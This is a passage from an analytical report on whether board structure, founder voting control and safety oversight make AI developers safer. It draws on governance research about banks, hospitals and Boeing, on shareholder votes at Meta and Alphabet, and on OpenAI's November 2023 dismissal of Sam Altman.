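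If this argument is right, requiring every company to separate the roles could benefit shareholders, since no company could then offer the chair to lure executives from the others. A rule for a single industry, such as AI, might backfire because the best managers could move to industries without it. This would matter less at a company run by its founders, who did not come through the executive job market and have more to lose by leaving.

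### Who counts as a separate chair?

Most of these studies record only whether the chief executive and the chair are different people. The chair could be an outsider, a retired chief executive who chose the current one, or a relative of the chief executive. In 2025, a director who was neither the chief executive nor independent chaired 20% of Russell 3000 boards, or about three in ten of the boards that this measure would count as separate. Even a chair who counts as independent may be a former chief executive who left the company more than three years ago.

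The definition also affects what older studies can show. Brickley, Coles and Jarrell found that companies with separate roles did no better, and later researchers have relied heavily on their work. But Balsam and colleagues point out that only 17 of the 661 companies in that sample had a chair from outside, so the study mostly tested the effect of having a former chief executive or another insider as chair.

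Balsam and colleagues studied outside chairs at S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2005, excluding financial companies and utilities. They did not count current or former employees or relatives of senior staff as outside chairs. Companies with outside chairs had higher Tobin's Q, and the relation held when the researchers compared each company with itself over time.

Using the share of companies in the same county with an outside chair as an instrument gave a weaker but still positive result. However, companies in the same county often belong to the same industry, so a local boom could raise their values regardless of who chaired them. The average outside chair had been on the board for 13 years and owned 3.4% of the company. That experience and ownership may explain some of the benefit, so a newcomer without shares might do less well.

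Outside chairs appeared more valuable where the chief executive was powerful and where outsiders found the company hard to monitor, for example because it spent heavily on research. They appeared less valuable at large, complex companies. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have all of these features to some degree, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

### What none of these studies measured

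None of these studies measured safety. Their outcomes were profits, share values, pay and dismissals.

An independent chair could plausibly make a developer safer by inviting the safety team to show the board test results that the chief executive would rather withhold. But in an emergency, the two leaders might lose time settling who can order a shutdown. No study here recorded which test results directors saw, whether a separate chair had ever delayed a dangerous product, or how many people the company's products harmed.

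## What does concentrated voting control do to a board?

If Meta appointed an independent chair, Mark Zuckerberg could remove that person, because his votes alone can replace the directors. Independent directors at any company with a controlling shareholder are in much the same position. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue that such directors have reasons to side with the controller and few reasons to resist, since they need the controller's support to join the board and to stay on it.

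A controlling shareholder limits how independent the directors can be, even if they all pass the listing rules' independence tests. The controller does not need to threaten them openly, because directors know that anyone who opposes the controller this year may not be renominated next year.

Meta counts 11 of the 12 directors it nominated in 2026 as independent. One of them, John Elkann, won re-election even though most of the votes other than Zuckerberg's went against him. He received 82.7% of the vote, but would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a post in the newsletter Mr. CorpGov. Elkann had missed more than a quarter of his meetings, which may have reduced his support.

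Controllers can also reward directors who cooperate. Lin (2021) studied the careers of supposedly independent directors and found that controllers often give them senior jobs or board seats at other firms under the controllers' control. These rewards are more likely when the controller has more such firms and when one person makes the decisions more completely. By that reasoning, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla as well as SpaceX, has more to offer a cooperative director than Zuckerberg does.

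Directors may still stand up to a controller. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that professional pride, integrity and legal duties also influence directors. They cite studies from Korea, Taiwan, India and China suggesting that independent directors can raise share values at controlled companies. Replacing a board also takes time, so directors who halted a release might prevent harm even if they lost their seats a month later.

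A controlling shareholder can also be a useful check on managers, with the power to dismiss them and a large financial reason to watch them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could provide that check at Alphabet, where Sundar Pichai is chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both the controlling shareholder and the chief executive, so he has no separate controlling shareholder to check him.

### Majority control with a minority stake

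A short formula gives a founder's voting power under a dual-class structure. If the founder owns a fraction *f* of the shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each, the founder's part of the total vote is:

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

If a founder holds shares with ten votes each and everyone else's shares have one, owning 5% of the company gives the founder about 34% of the votes. Owning 9.1% gives the founder half the votes, and owning 15% gives about 64%.

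Shares with no votes let a founder keep control with an even smaller stake. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, calculates that the ten-vote Class B shares make up 6.9% of all shares but have 58.9% of the votes. Another 45% of Alphabet's shares have no vote. If each of those had one vote, the Class B holders would have 42.6% of the votes and could be outvoted.

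In 2012, Google (now Alphabet) adopted a plan to issue non-voting shares so it could raise money without weakening its founders' control. A special committee of independent directors negotiated and approved the terms. Bebchuk and Hamdani think the committee's approval would have meant more if outside shareholders had been able to elect, or at least veto, two of the directors.

At Anthropic, the founders' single Class F share always has 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders vote against a proposal, it fails even when every other shareholder supports it, because the others have only 49.9% of the vote.

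A shareholder can block proposals with less than half of all votes, because some other shareholders don't vote. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, shareholders cast 12.37 billion of the 14.18 billion available votes on most items. With that turnout, about 44% of all votes would have been enough to defeat a proposal.

The gap between a controller's votes and her equity also affects her incentives. Suppose a project would lose the company $1 billion but give its controlling founder prestige that she values at $150 million. She would go ahead if she owned 10% of the company, because her share of the loss would be $100 million, but she would refuse if she owned half, because her share would be $500 million. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite studies of American dual-class companies, Indian business groups and corporate borrowing that link a wider gap to more serious conflicts between controllers and other investors.

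### Large owners and company performance

Owners choose how much of a company to hold, so research on ownership has the same endogeneity problem as research on boards. Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, studied 511 large American companies, where the five largest shareholders together owned anything from 1.3% to 87.1% of the stock. The average was 24.8%. Much of this variation, they argued, reflected the kind of business:

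- Larger companies had more dispersed owners, since a given percentage costs more to buy and puts more of the buyer's wealth at risk.
- Companies with unstable profits had more concentrated owners, who gain more from close control when it is hard to tell bad management from bad luck.
- Regulated utilities and financial companies had more dispersed owners, perhaps because regulators do some of the monitoring.
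- Media and sports companies had more concentrated owners, who may enjoy influencing public opinion or winning championships enough to accept lower profits.

Demsetz and Lehn found no significant relation between concentrated ownership and profit. According to Miwa and Ramseyer's *Does Ownership Matter?* (2003), this fits Demsetz and Lehn's view that companies tend to have the owners that suit them. That tendency would hide any effect of ownership on profit, and the same problem can arise in studies of boards.

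AI developers seem to fit two of these reasons for concentrated control, because their business is unpredictable and their founders may care about influencing the technology as much as newspaper owners care about influencing opinion. Their size should make concentrated control less likely. But Demsetz and Lehn measured stock ownership, and dual-class shares let founders keep control of a huge company without paying for a huge stake in it.

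Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management ownership and market valuation*, found that among Fortune 500 companies, Tobin's Q, their measure of company value, rose as the board's combined stake increased to about 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and perhaps rose again beyond that. They had looked for a nonlinear relation, which a straight line could miss because the rises and falls can cancel out.

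They suggest that managers' ownership has two effects. A larger stake always gives managers more reason to care about the company's value. Between 5% and 25%, however, managers also tend to gain the votes, board control or founder status that make them hard to remove. Beyond 25% they are already secure, so a larger stake adds little to their power but still improves their incentives.

Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) object that Morck and colleagues ignored endogeneity. For example, a founder who expects her company to do well has good reason to keep a larger stake, so the company's high value could explain her stake rather than result from it.

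Adams and colleagues list several later studies of the problem. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia found that the relation between managers' stakes and performance weakened once they controlled for company traits that don't change over time. Coles, Lemmon and Meschke built a model in which ownership and performance both result from the same choices. Suppose a founder's effort matters a great deal at one company and very little at another, so the first gives its founder a 20% stake to keep her working hard and the second gives its founder 2%. The first may well be worth more, which could mislead a researcher into concluding that larger stakes make companies more valuable, but raising the second founder's stake to 20% would achieve almost nothing.

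A founder's control may also become less useful as a company ages. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management Ownership and Corporate Performance*, an earlier version of their study, report weak evidence that older companies were worth less when a member of the founding family ran them than when an unrelated manager did. Their finding is about who runs a company, not about dual-class shares. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends phasing out dual-class shares over seven years, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a record of a shareholder proposal. Alphabet and Meta have kept theirs for more than seven years.

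All of this research measured profit or company value. For safety, how a controller uses the freedom to ignore other shareholders matters more.

### Protection for caution, or for recklessness

A controlling founder can delay a dangerous model without fear of dismissal. If the delay costs the company $1 billion, a founder with a 10% stake bears $100 million of that and other investors bear the rest. A careful founder whose voting power exceeds their ownership stake can therefore spend other investors' money on safety, just as another founder might waste it on prestige.

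Demsetz and Lehn report that Walt Disney kept many of his company's films off television, and that the share price rose by 25% shortly after he died. Financial analysts reportedly thought his policy had held the price down. Share prices also rose after the deaths of two other dominant owners, by 42% and 22%. Demsetz and Lehn offer these cases only as anecdotes, but the Disney case suggests that a controller can keep a commercially valuable product off the market for years.

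Anthropic relies on this argument. Its prospectus warns that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, The Straits Times reports. As examples of restraint, the company cites limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, and choosing not to build image or video generators. But it made both choices before it had public shareholders, so they don't show that the founders needed 50.1% of the vote to make them. Not building image or video generators also freed computing power for other research, and might have made commercial sense anyway.

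Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares to charity. Together they own roughly 9% of the company, so they would keep about 1.8%. A decision that cut Anthropic's value by $10 billion would cost them about $180 million personally, whether it was cautious or reckless, so their finances give them little reason to choose one over the other. Much depends on what they and their successors will want.

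Voting control also protects a founder who isn't cautious. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. If those shareholders were right about the danger, Zuckerberg's control allowed the company to ignore a useful warning.

It is less clear that Meta's other shareholders would have forced it to change. In May 2026, three months before the settlement, a proposal on child safety and executive pay received 3.4% of the vote. Without Zuckerberg's votes it would have received only 11.1%, so his control did not cause its defeat. Some investors may have cared about children's safety but disliked using executive pay to improve it.

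### How outside shareholders voted

The table makes a similar comparison for other votes at Meta and Alphabet. It gives each proposal's support among all votes, then an estimate that excludes Zuckerberg's votes at Meta or the Class B votes at Alphabet. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Meeting | Proposal | All votes | Estimate without controlling votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (now Meta), 2019 | Replace Zuckerberg as chair | – | 67% |
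| Meta, 2024 | Let the lead independent director add items to the board's agenda | 17.7% | More than half |
| Meta, 2026 | One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
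| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Neither company publishes results by share class, so the last column is approximate. At Alphabet, shareholders cast 3,847 million votes for the equal-voting proposal and 8,503 million against, and about 20 million abstained. Subtracting the 8,358 million Class B votes from those against leaves 145 million, which puts support among the remaining votes at 95.9%, counting abstentions.

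This assumes that every Class B holder voted with the board. Directors and executives hold 92.2% of those shares, and if all the other Class B holders had voted for equal voting, support among ordinary shareholders would still have been about 80%. If some Class B holders did vote against the board, the calculation overstates support among ordinary shareholders, so Alphabet's AI proposals would still have lost among them.

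The figures for Meta are less certain. Mr. CorpGov estimates that 64.7% of votes other than Zuckerberg's favored publishing voting results by share class, but *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, puts that share at slightly under half.

Founder control blocked changes to Meta's board. The Star's *Facebook investors vote for change at top but they can't win* (2019) reports a 67% vote for a new chair. Trillium's *Facebook, Inc* (2020), the text of a later proposal, gives the figure as 68% after excluding the votes of 13 executives and directors. Supporters put the 2020 figure at 63%, according to a PRI record. Zuckerberg remained chair each time.

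Investors then asked for a much smaller change. Their 2024 proposal would have let Zuckerberg and the lead independent director each put items on the board's agenda without the other's agreement (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2024). This might matter for safety, because the lead independent director could then make the board discuss a worrying test result. SHARE, which helped file the proposal, says most independent shareholders supported it, but it received 17.7% of the total vote.

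The AI proposals would have failed at both companies in 2026 even without the founders' votes. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board on AI unless somebody identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. It adds that investors may also have worried about overloading Alphabet's audit committee. Alphabet's board opposed the proposal partly because it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, although the committee met only once that year.

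In 2024, most independent shareholders at Meta supported a proposal on the risks of generative AI, according to *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, a statement by Open MIC, one of the groups behind the proposal. Institutional Shareholder Services, an adviser to investors, had recommended voting for it. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, which suggests that enthusiasm has faded, though the proposals differed from year to year.

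These votes are a poor test of the argument that voting control protects caution. Shareholders at the two companies made 20 proposals in 2026, none of them for faster releases or less spending on safety. Investors who want speed may not need to propose it when management wants it too. A better test would be a case in which a controlling founder insisted on a costly delay that investors opposed.

The results also raise doubts about Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal to let outside shareholders choose some directors. The American Stock Exchange once required something similar at certain dual-class companies, and Britain, Italy and Israel have introduced their own versions. But Bebchuk and Hamdani would give these directors a special role only when the controller's interests conflict with other investors', such as when the company buys something from its founder. They would leave ordinary strategy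 to the controller, which would usually include releasing a risky model. Even with a wider role, the directors would answer to investors who mostly voted against the AI proposals in 2026.

Anthropic's Trust comes closer to what safety might require, because the directors it elects don't depend on the founders or the investors for re-election, at least while the Trust keeps its powers.

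## Do boards make companies in other dangerous industries safer?

A bank's failure can hurt people who own none of its shares, including depositors who lose savings and taxpayers who pay for a rescue. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit hundreds of banks at once, so researchers could check whether the makeup of banks' boards before the crisis was related to how the banks fared. There is also evidence from hospitals, aircraft makers and food companies, but much less of it comes from large samples.

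### Independent boards in the financial crisis

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 banks, brokerages and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. They compared each firm's board in December 2006 with its share returns from January 2007 to September 2008, just before the largest government rescues. The average return was −29%. Firms whose proportion of independent directors was 10 percentage points higher had returns about 4 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3 points lower, calculated from the published t-statistic). As in Wintoki and colleagues' research on profits, "independent" meant only that a director was not an employee.

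Independent directors might have done worse because they pushed managers into risky bets. A chief executive's career and much of her wealth depend on one company, while shareholders can spread their money across many, so she may want less risk than they do. Masulis describes research by Gormley and Matsa, which found that chief executives who had become better protected from takeovers bought businesses that made their companies more stable but were, on average, unprofitable. A board that looked after shareholders well would have blocked many of those purchases, leaving the company riskier.

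But the firms with more independent boards don't seem to have taken more risk before the crisis. Erkens and colleagues found no clear relation between independence and either a firm's estimated chance of default in 2006 or the volatility of its shares over the previous three years. Firms with more institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension plans, did take more risk, and they lost more in the crisis.

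Once the crisis had started, the firms with more independent boards raised more money by selling new shares. This can be a bad deal for shareholders. Suppose a bank owes 100 and its assets are worth only 95. If shareholders put in another 10, the assets rise to 105. The lenders then get their full 100 and the shareholders are left with 5, so half of the new money has gone to the lenders.

Investors seem to have seen it this way. When firms announced share sales, their share prices fell by about 2.3% relative to the world market, but the cost of insuring their debt against default also fell. Among firms with similar earlier returns, those that raised more capital were less likely to disappear from the stock exchange, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. Share sales could therefore make independent boards look bad in a study of returns and good in a study of bank failures.

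If this explanation is right, some outside directors accepted a loss for shareholders to reduce the danger of a collapse, which is encouraging for safety. But the evidence for it is fairly weak. When Erkens and colleagues left out the 57 firms that had raised capital, the relation between independence and returns was no longer statistically significant. Returns were about 1 point lower for every 10 points of independence, with an interval from 5.7 points lower to 3.5 points higher. That interval still includes the original estimate of 4 points lower, so something else could account for much of the relation.

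They also argue that endogeneity is less of a problem here because the crisis came from outside the firms. But the crisis did not determine which firms had many outside directors, and those firms may have had different businesses or stricter regulators. These firms also wrote down the value of more assets, which could mean they had made worse investments or that their directors insisted on admitting losses sooner.

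Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, report a similar result for large banks around the world. Banks whose boards were more "shareholder-friendly", a broader measure than independence, generally had worse returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that either the conventional view of good boards is wrong, or these banks had taken risks that investors liked at the time. They favor the second explanation because the banks with the best returns in 2006 suffered the largest losses. In slides, Stulz (2012) adds that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were already closer to default in 2006, and that theory gives no reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

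Evidence from government bailouts is harder to interpret. Adams (2009), in *Governance and the Financial Crisis*, found that US banks that received bailout money had more independent boards than other banks. Minton, Taillard and Williamson also found that banks with more independent boards were more likely to receive it, but that those banks had been less risky before the crisis by market measures. Receiving a bailout is a poor measure of recklessness because a cautious board might accept government capital early, just as some boards raised capital early by selling shares.

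Independent directors may also have known too little about banking. In about 69% of yearly observations of large US banks from 1995 to 2010, no independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in finance. But the evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Minton and colleagues found that banks whose boards had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. Other research found that banks whose outside directors had more financial experience did better in the crisis and failed less often. Expertise may help directors spot dangers, but it may also make them more confident about taking risks.

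### Risk officers with real power

Becht, Bolton and Röell (2011) reviewed the evidence in *Why Bank Governance is Different* and concluded that banks with less independent boards lost less on average, as did banks with stronger chief risk officers. A chief risk officer is the executive who monitors risks across the whole bank.

The most detailed evidence on risk officers comes from 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, combined six measures into a yearly index for each bank:

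- whether it had a chief risk officer or equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk during it, and a smaller share of bad loans. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method. That would mean an average loss on the worst days of about 4.1% to 4.4%, compared with the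 overall average of 4.7%.

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, even if the officer has no effect on risk. Comparing each bank only with itself over time gave the larger estimate of 13%, but a bank that becomes more cautious could still both cut its risks and promote its risk officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried two ways around this problem. First, they used the change in risk management at other banks of similar size from 1998 to 2000 as an instrument. But similar-sized banks often have similar businesses and similar hopes of a government rescue, either of which could affect their risk directly. Second, they used dynamic panel GMM, where the test of the instruments gave a p-value of 1. A value that high often means that a study has too many instruments for the test to detect a problem. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that strong risk management probably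 lowers risk, that changes in a bank's caution probably affect both its risk management and its risk, and that these two effects are very hard to separate.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the board. During the crisis, lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced, active risk committee. Over the longer period, only the risk officer's relative pay was statistically significant in comparisons between banks, and neither part of the index was significant alone when each bank was compared with itself over time. The evidence for the committee therefore comes mostly from the two crisis years.

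Having a risk officer was clearly not enough. In 1994, 40% of the banks had one, and by 2008 all did, including those that came close to collapse. The officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations. Reporting lines may matter as well. Aebi et al. (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

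All these studies measure risk largely through share prices and loans. A bank's shareholders can lose a lot of money without its depositors being harmed, so tail risk is only a rough guide to the danger to everyone else.

### Hospital boards and patients

Research on hospital boards is more directly about safety, because patients can die when care is bad. *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 non-profit US hospitals. Fewer than half named quality of care as one of their board's top two priorities, and only a minority of boards had received training in it. Boards at high-performing hospitals gave quality much more attention than those at low-performing ones.

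The survey also found that chairs were overconfident. No chair of a low-performing hospital thought its care was worse than a typical hospital's, and more than half thought it was better. These boards could have checked, because the government published comparative figures.

Jha and Epstein measured performance by how often patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia got the recommended treatment. This is a safety process, though one closely connected to outcomes. The survey cannot show that boards improved performance. Good managers may routinely bring quality reports to the board, and the chair of a successful hospital may describe the board's work more generously.

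*Hospital Board and Management Practices Are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance on Clinical Quality Metrics* (Tsai et al., 2015) found that hospitals in the United States and England with better management gave better care, and that hospitals with better boards had better management. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, front-line managers also monitored it more closely. Boards could plausibly make patients safer in this way, but these findings are correlations, and a capable chief executive could have improved both the management and the board.

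### Recalls, injuries and pollution

Counting safety events can mislead even when the data are good. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls by 92 medical-product companies from 2002 to 2013. Companies with women on their boards announced recalls for the most serious defects 28 days sooner. They also announced more than twice as many recalls for minor defects. If every recall were counted as a failure, these boards would appear to have made products more dangerous, when they may only have been quicker to warn customers. Companies that appoint women may also differ in other ways that affect recalls.

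*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that workers suffered more injuries at companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Managers may have cut safety spending or overworked staff to meet those forecasts. The study is about pressure from investors, not board structure, but an independent director who rewards managers for hitting profit targets could add to that pressure.

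Shive and Forster (2020) studied US greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016 in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*. Private companies without a financial sponsor polluted less than listed ones, although they face less scrutiny from outside investors. Among listed companies, those with larger boards or more mutual-fund ownership emitted less. At banks, by contrast, greater institutional ownership was associated with more risk, so the effect of a governance arrangement may depend on which harm a researcher measures.

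### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

Boeing would have scored well on board independence because its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was the only executive on the board, although he was also its chair. Yet no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, according to a later shareholder lawsuit. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board had no regular time for discussing safety and did not require managers to report on it. When managers did mention safety, it was mostly in passing, during production updates. The lawsuit also alleged that directors treated the first crash mainly as a legal and public-relations problem and delayed their own investigation.

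After the second crash, Boeing's board made several of the changes that reformers usually want. It set up a temporary committee on how the company designed aircraft and then, in August 2019, a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. It removed Muilenburg as chair in October and dismissed him in December.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing when the plane left the factory. The next month, experts appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, reported that Boeing's senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently.

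The committee did not prevent the blowout, but it may have prevented other accidents, and nobody knows what Boeing's record would have been without it. A board committee also does not supervise factory work, so it can approve a sound paperwork policy that a mechanic then fails to follow.

### Committees that follow accidents

Companies often create safety committees because something has gone wrong, so selection bias can make a useful committee look harmful. Suppose 20 hazardous companies each have a 50% chance of an accident every year, and 80 safer ones each have a 5% chance. Every company that has an accident sets up a committee, which then cuts that company's risk by a fifth.

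After an average first year, 10 hazardous companies and 4 safer ones have committees. In the second year, about 30% of the companies with committees have an accident, compared with about 10% of those without. Committees are therefore associated with about three times the accident rate, even though each one made its company safer.

Comparing the same companies before and after they formed committees can mislead in the opposite direction. All 14 had an accident in the first year, but only about 37% would have one in the second year even if the committees had no effect.

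Not every company reacts to a disaster, either. US banks suffered heavy losses after Russia's financial crisis in 1998, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk that year did not strengthen their risk management any more than the others did, and still had weaker risk management in later years. In such an industry, companies with strong controls would tend to be those that were already cautious, so comparing companies could make the controls look more effective than they are.

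### The legal duty to watch over safety

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Under a standard from the 1996 *Caremark* case, shareholders can hold directors liable for setting up no system for reporting serious problems to the board, or for knowingly ignoring the one they had. Poor judgement is not enough for liability, so most such claims fail.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court, applied this standard to safety. In 2015, ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee oversaw food safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and managers who received alarming reports did not pass them on.

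Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had to follow food-safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that this did not show the board itself had tried to monitor safety. Because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, the directors had to try to set up a reasonable system for the board to monitor it. The court allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

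The ruling also shows that formal independence can differ from actual independence. One Blue Bell director had retired from his job at the company, but he owed his career to the family that ran it, and the family had helped get a college building named after him. The court doubted that he could impartially judge a lawsuit against the chief executive, a member of that family. At a listed company, the presumption of independence that Delaware added in 2025 might now make it harder to challenge a director's independence on such grounds.

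In September 2021, a lower Delaware court relied on *Marchand* to let the claim against Boeing's directors proceed. The FAA's oversight of Boeing did not excuse the board from doing its own. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety.

The duty of oversight requires directors to try to learn about safety, but it does not require them to choose the safest course. A board that hears a frank warning every month and still approves a risky product would probably have met this duty, as long as the product was legal. Shareholders sue over breaches on the company's behalf, so damages compensate the company for its losses, not the people its product hurt. Boards may respond to the duty by improving their minutes as much as their questions about safety.

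OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and a court could well consider the safety of their models mission critical. But the courts in *Marchand* and the Boeing case could refer to deaths, recalls and established safety rules. A court would find it harder to decide what counts as a reasonable monitoring system for a danger that has not yet occurred.

### What could carry over to AI developers

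The case for giving boards regular safety information is probably the easiest to apply to AI developers. Hospitals whose boards used quality data had managers who paid more attention to quality, and the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing allegedly had no routine for hearing bad news. An AI developer's board could require test results and reports of near misses at every meeting, but it would have less to compare them with. A hospital board can compare its infection rate with the national average, whereas AI developers run different tests on different models.

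The banking evidence on authority could also apply to AI developers. A developer can appoint a head of safety as easily as banks appointed risk officers, so knowing that person's rank and pay, and whether they report to the board, would be more informative than knowing that the post exists. But a bank's risk officer has tools that an AI developer's head of safety lacks, such as dollar limits on how much a trader may lose.

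Expertise on the board is less certain to help. If the finding by Minton and colleagues applies to AI developers, a board of technical experts might approve riskier projects. A developer may need experts who are also willing to delay a product when the delay would lose the company money.

The biggest obstacle to comparing AI developers with companies in other dangerous industries is that those companies face outside inspection. Bank examiners can demand records, hospital accreditors visit wards, and the FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Frontier AI developers have had no close equivalent. Adams says there is no satisfactory answer yet on whether regulators add to a board's work or replace it. If boards are useful mainly because they act on what inspectors find, they would achieve less at an AI developer. But if boards relax because they assume a regulator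 is watching, a board without one might be more careful.

Outsiders can also influence a company through its board. When the US Treasury bailed out banks during the financial crisis, it gained the right to appoint directors at any bank that missed six dividend payments to the government. *The carrot and the stick* reports that an unusual number of banks stopped at five missed payments, which suggests their managers badly wanted to avoid such directors. Where the Treasury appointed them, the banks' performance improved and their chief executives' pay fell. A similar threat might influence an AI developer, but it would need a trigger as easy to verify as a missed payment, and some developers would presumably stop just before reaching it.

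Bad loans and untreated patients are common enough for researchers to compare institutions. Air crashes are rare, but investigators examine each one and publish what they find. A board can learn from either kind of record. The AI accidents that worry people most may be as rare as air crashes and much harder to trace to a particular decision, so a developer's board could oversee safety badly for years without any visible sign.

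## What have AI developers' boards done when safety was at stake?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used a board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave. Since then, several AI developers have paused training, restricted new models or withdrawn them, but it is usually hard to tell whether their boards influenced those decisions.

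### Five days in November 2023

A non-profit board of six people then controlled OpenAI. Altman was one of them, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, was the chair. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders made up a majority.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as chair. Brockman resigns. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. |
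| Saturday, November 18 | Investors press the board to bring Altman back. |
| Sunday, November 19 | Talks about his return fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati. |
| Monday, November 20 | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board reinstates Altman and resigns. Sutskever signs their letter. |
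| Tuesday, November 21 | The two sides agree that Altman will return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner leave the board. D'Angelo stays, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join him. |

The board had the authority to dismiss Altman and used it, but the decision failed because employees refused to accept it. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable, since they could go without losing their income or their colleagues. Many also stood to lose money if OpenAI fell apart, because they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion. But money may not have been their main reason for objecting. The board had told them almost nothing about why it had acted, beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

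The board had neither a successor the staff would accept nor an explanation they could believe, and more independent directors would not have solved this problem.

### Why the directors acted

OpenAI later commissioned an independent review from the law firm WilmerHale. Stokel-Walker reports that the reviewers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, and that people still dispute what happened. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

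Toner gave a fuller account in a 2024 podcast interview. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor, who had become the chair, responded that the review had concluded the dismissal was not about product safety.

These two accounts can be reconciled. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety have a safety problem, even if they don't object to any particular product. A reviewer could fairly describe that as a breakdown in trust. If Toner is right, the board had trouble finding out about potential harms, which is the first step in preventing them.

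Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also produced some sworn evidence. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Murati had supplied many of the screenshots in it. Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

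That last detail matters for the debate about independence because it is one of the few pieces of evidence from an AI developer that who sits on the board can affect whether the board acts. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, so the board might not have acted on the same complaints a year before. However, the detail comes from the recollection of one person, who had helped to remove Altman and then changed sides.

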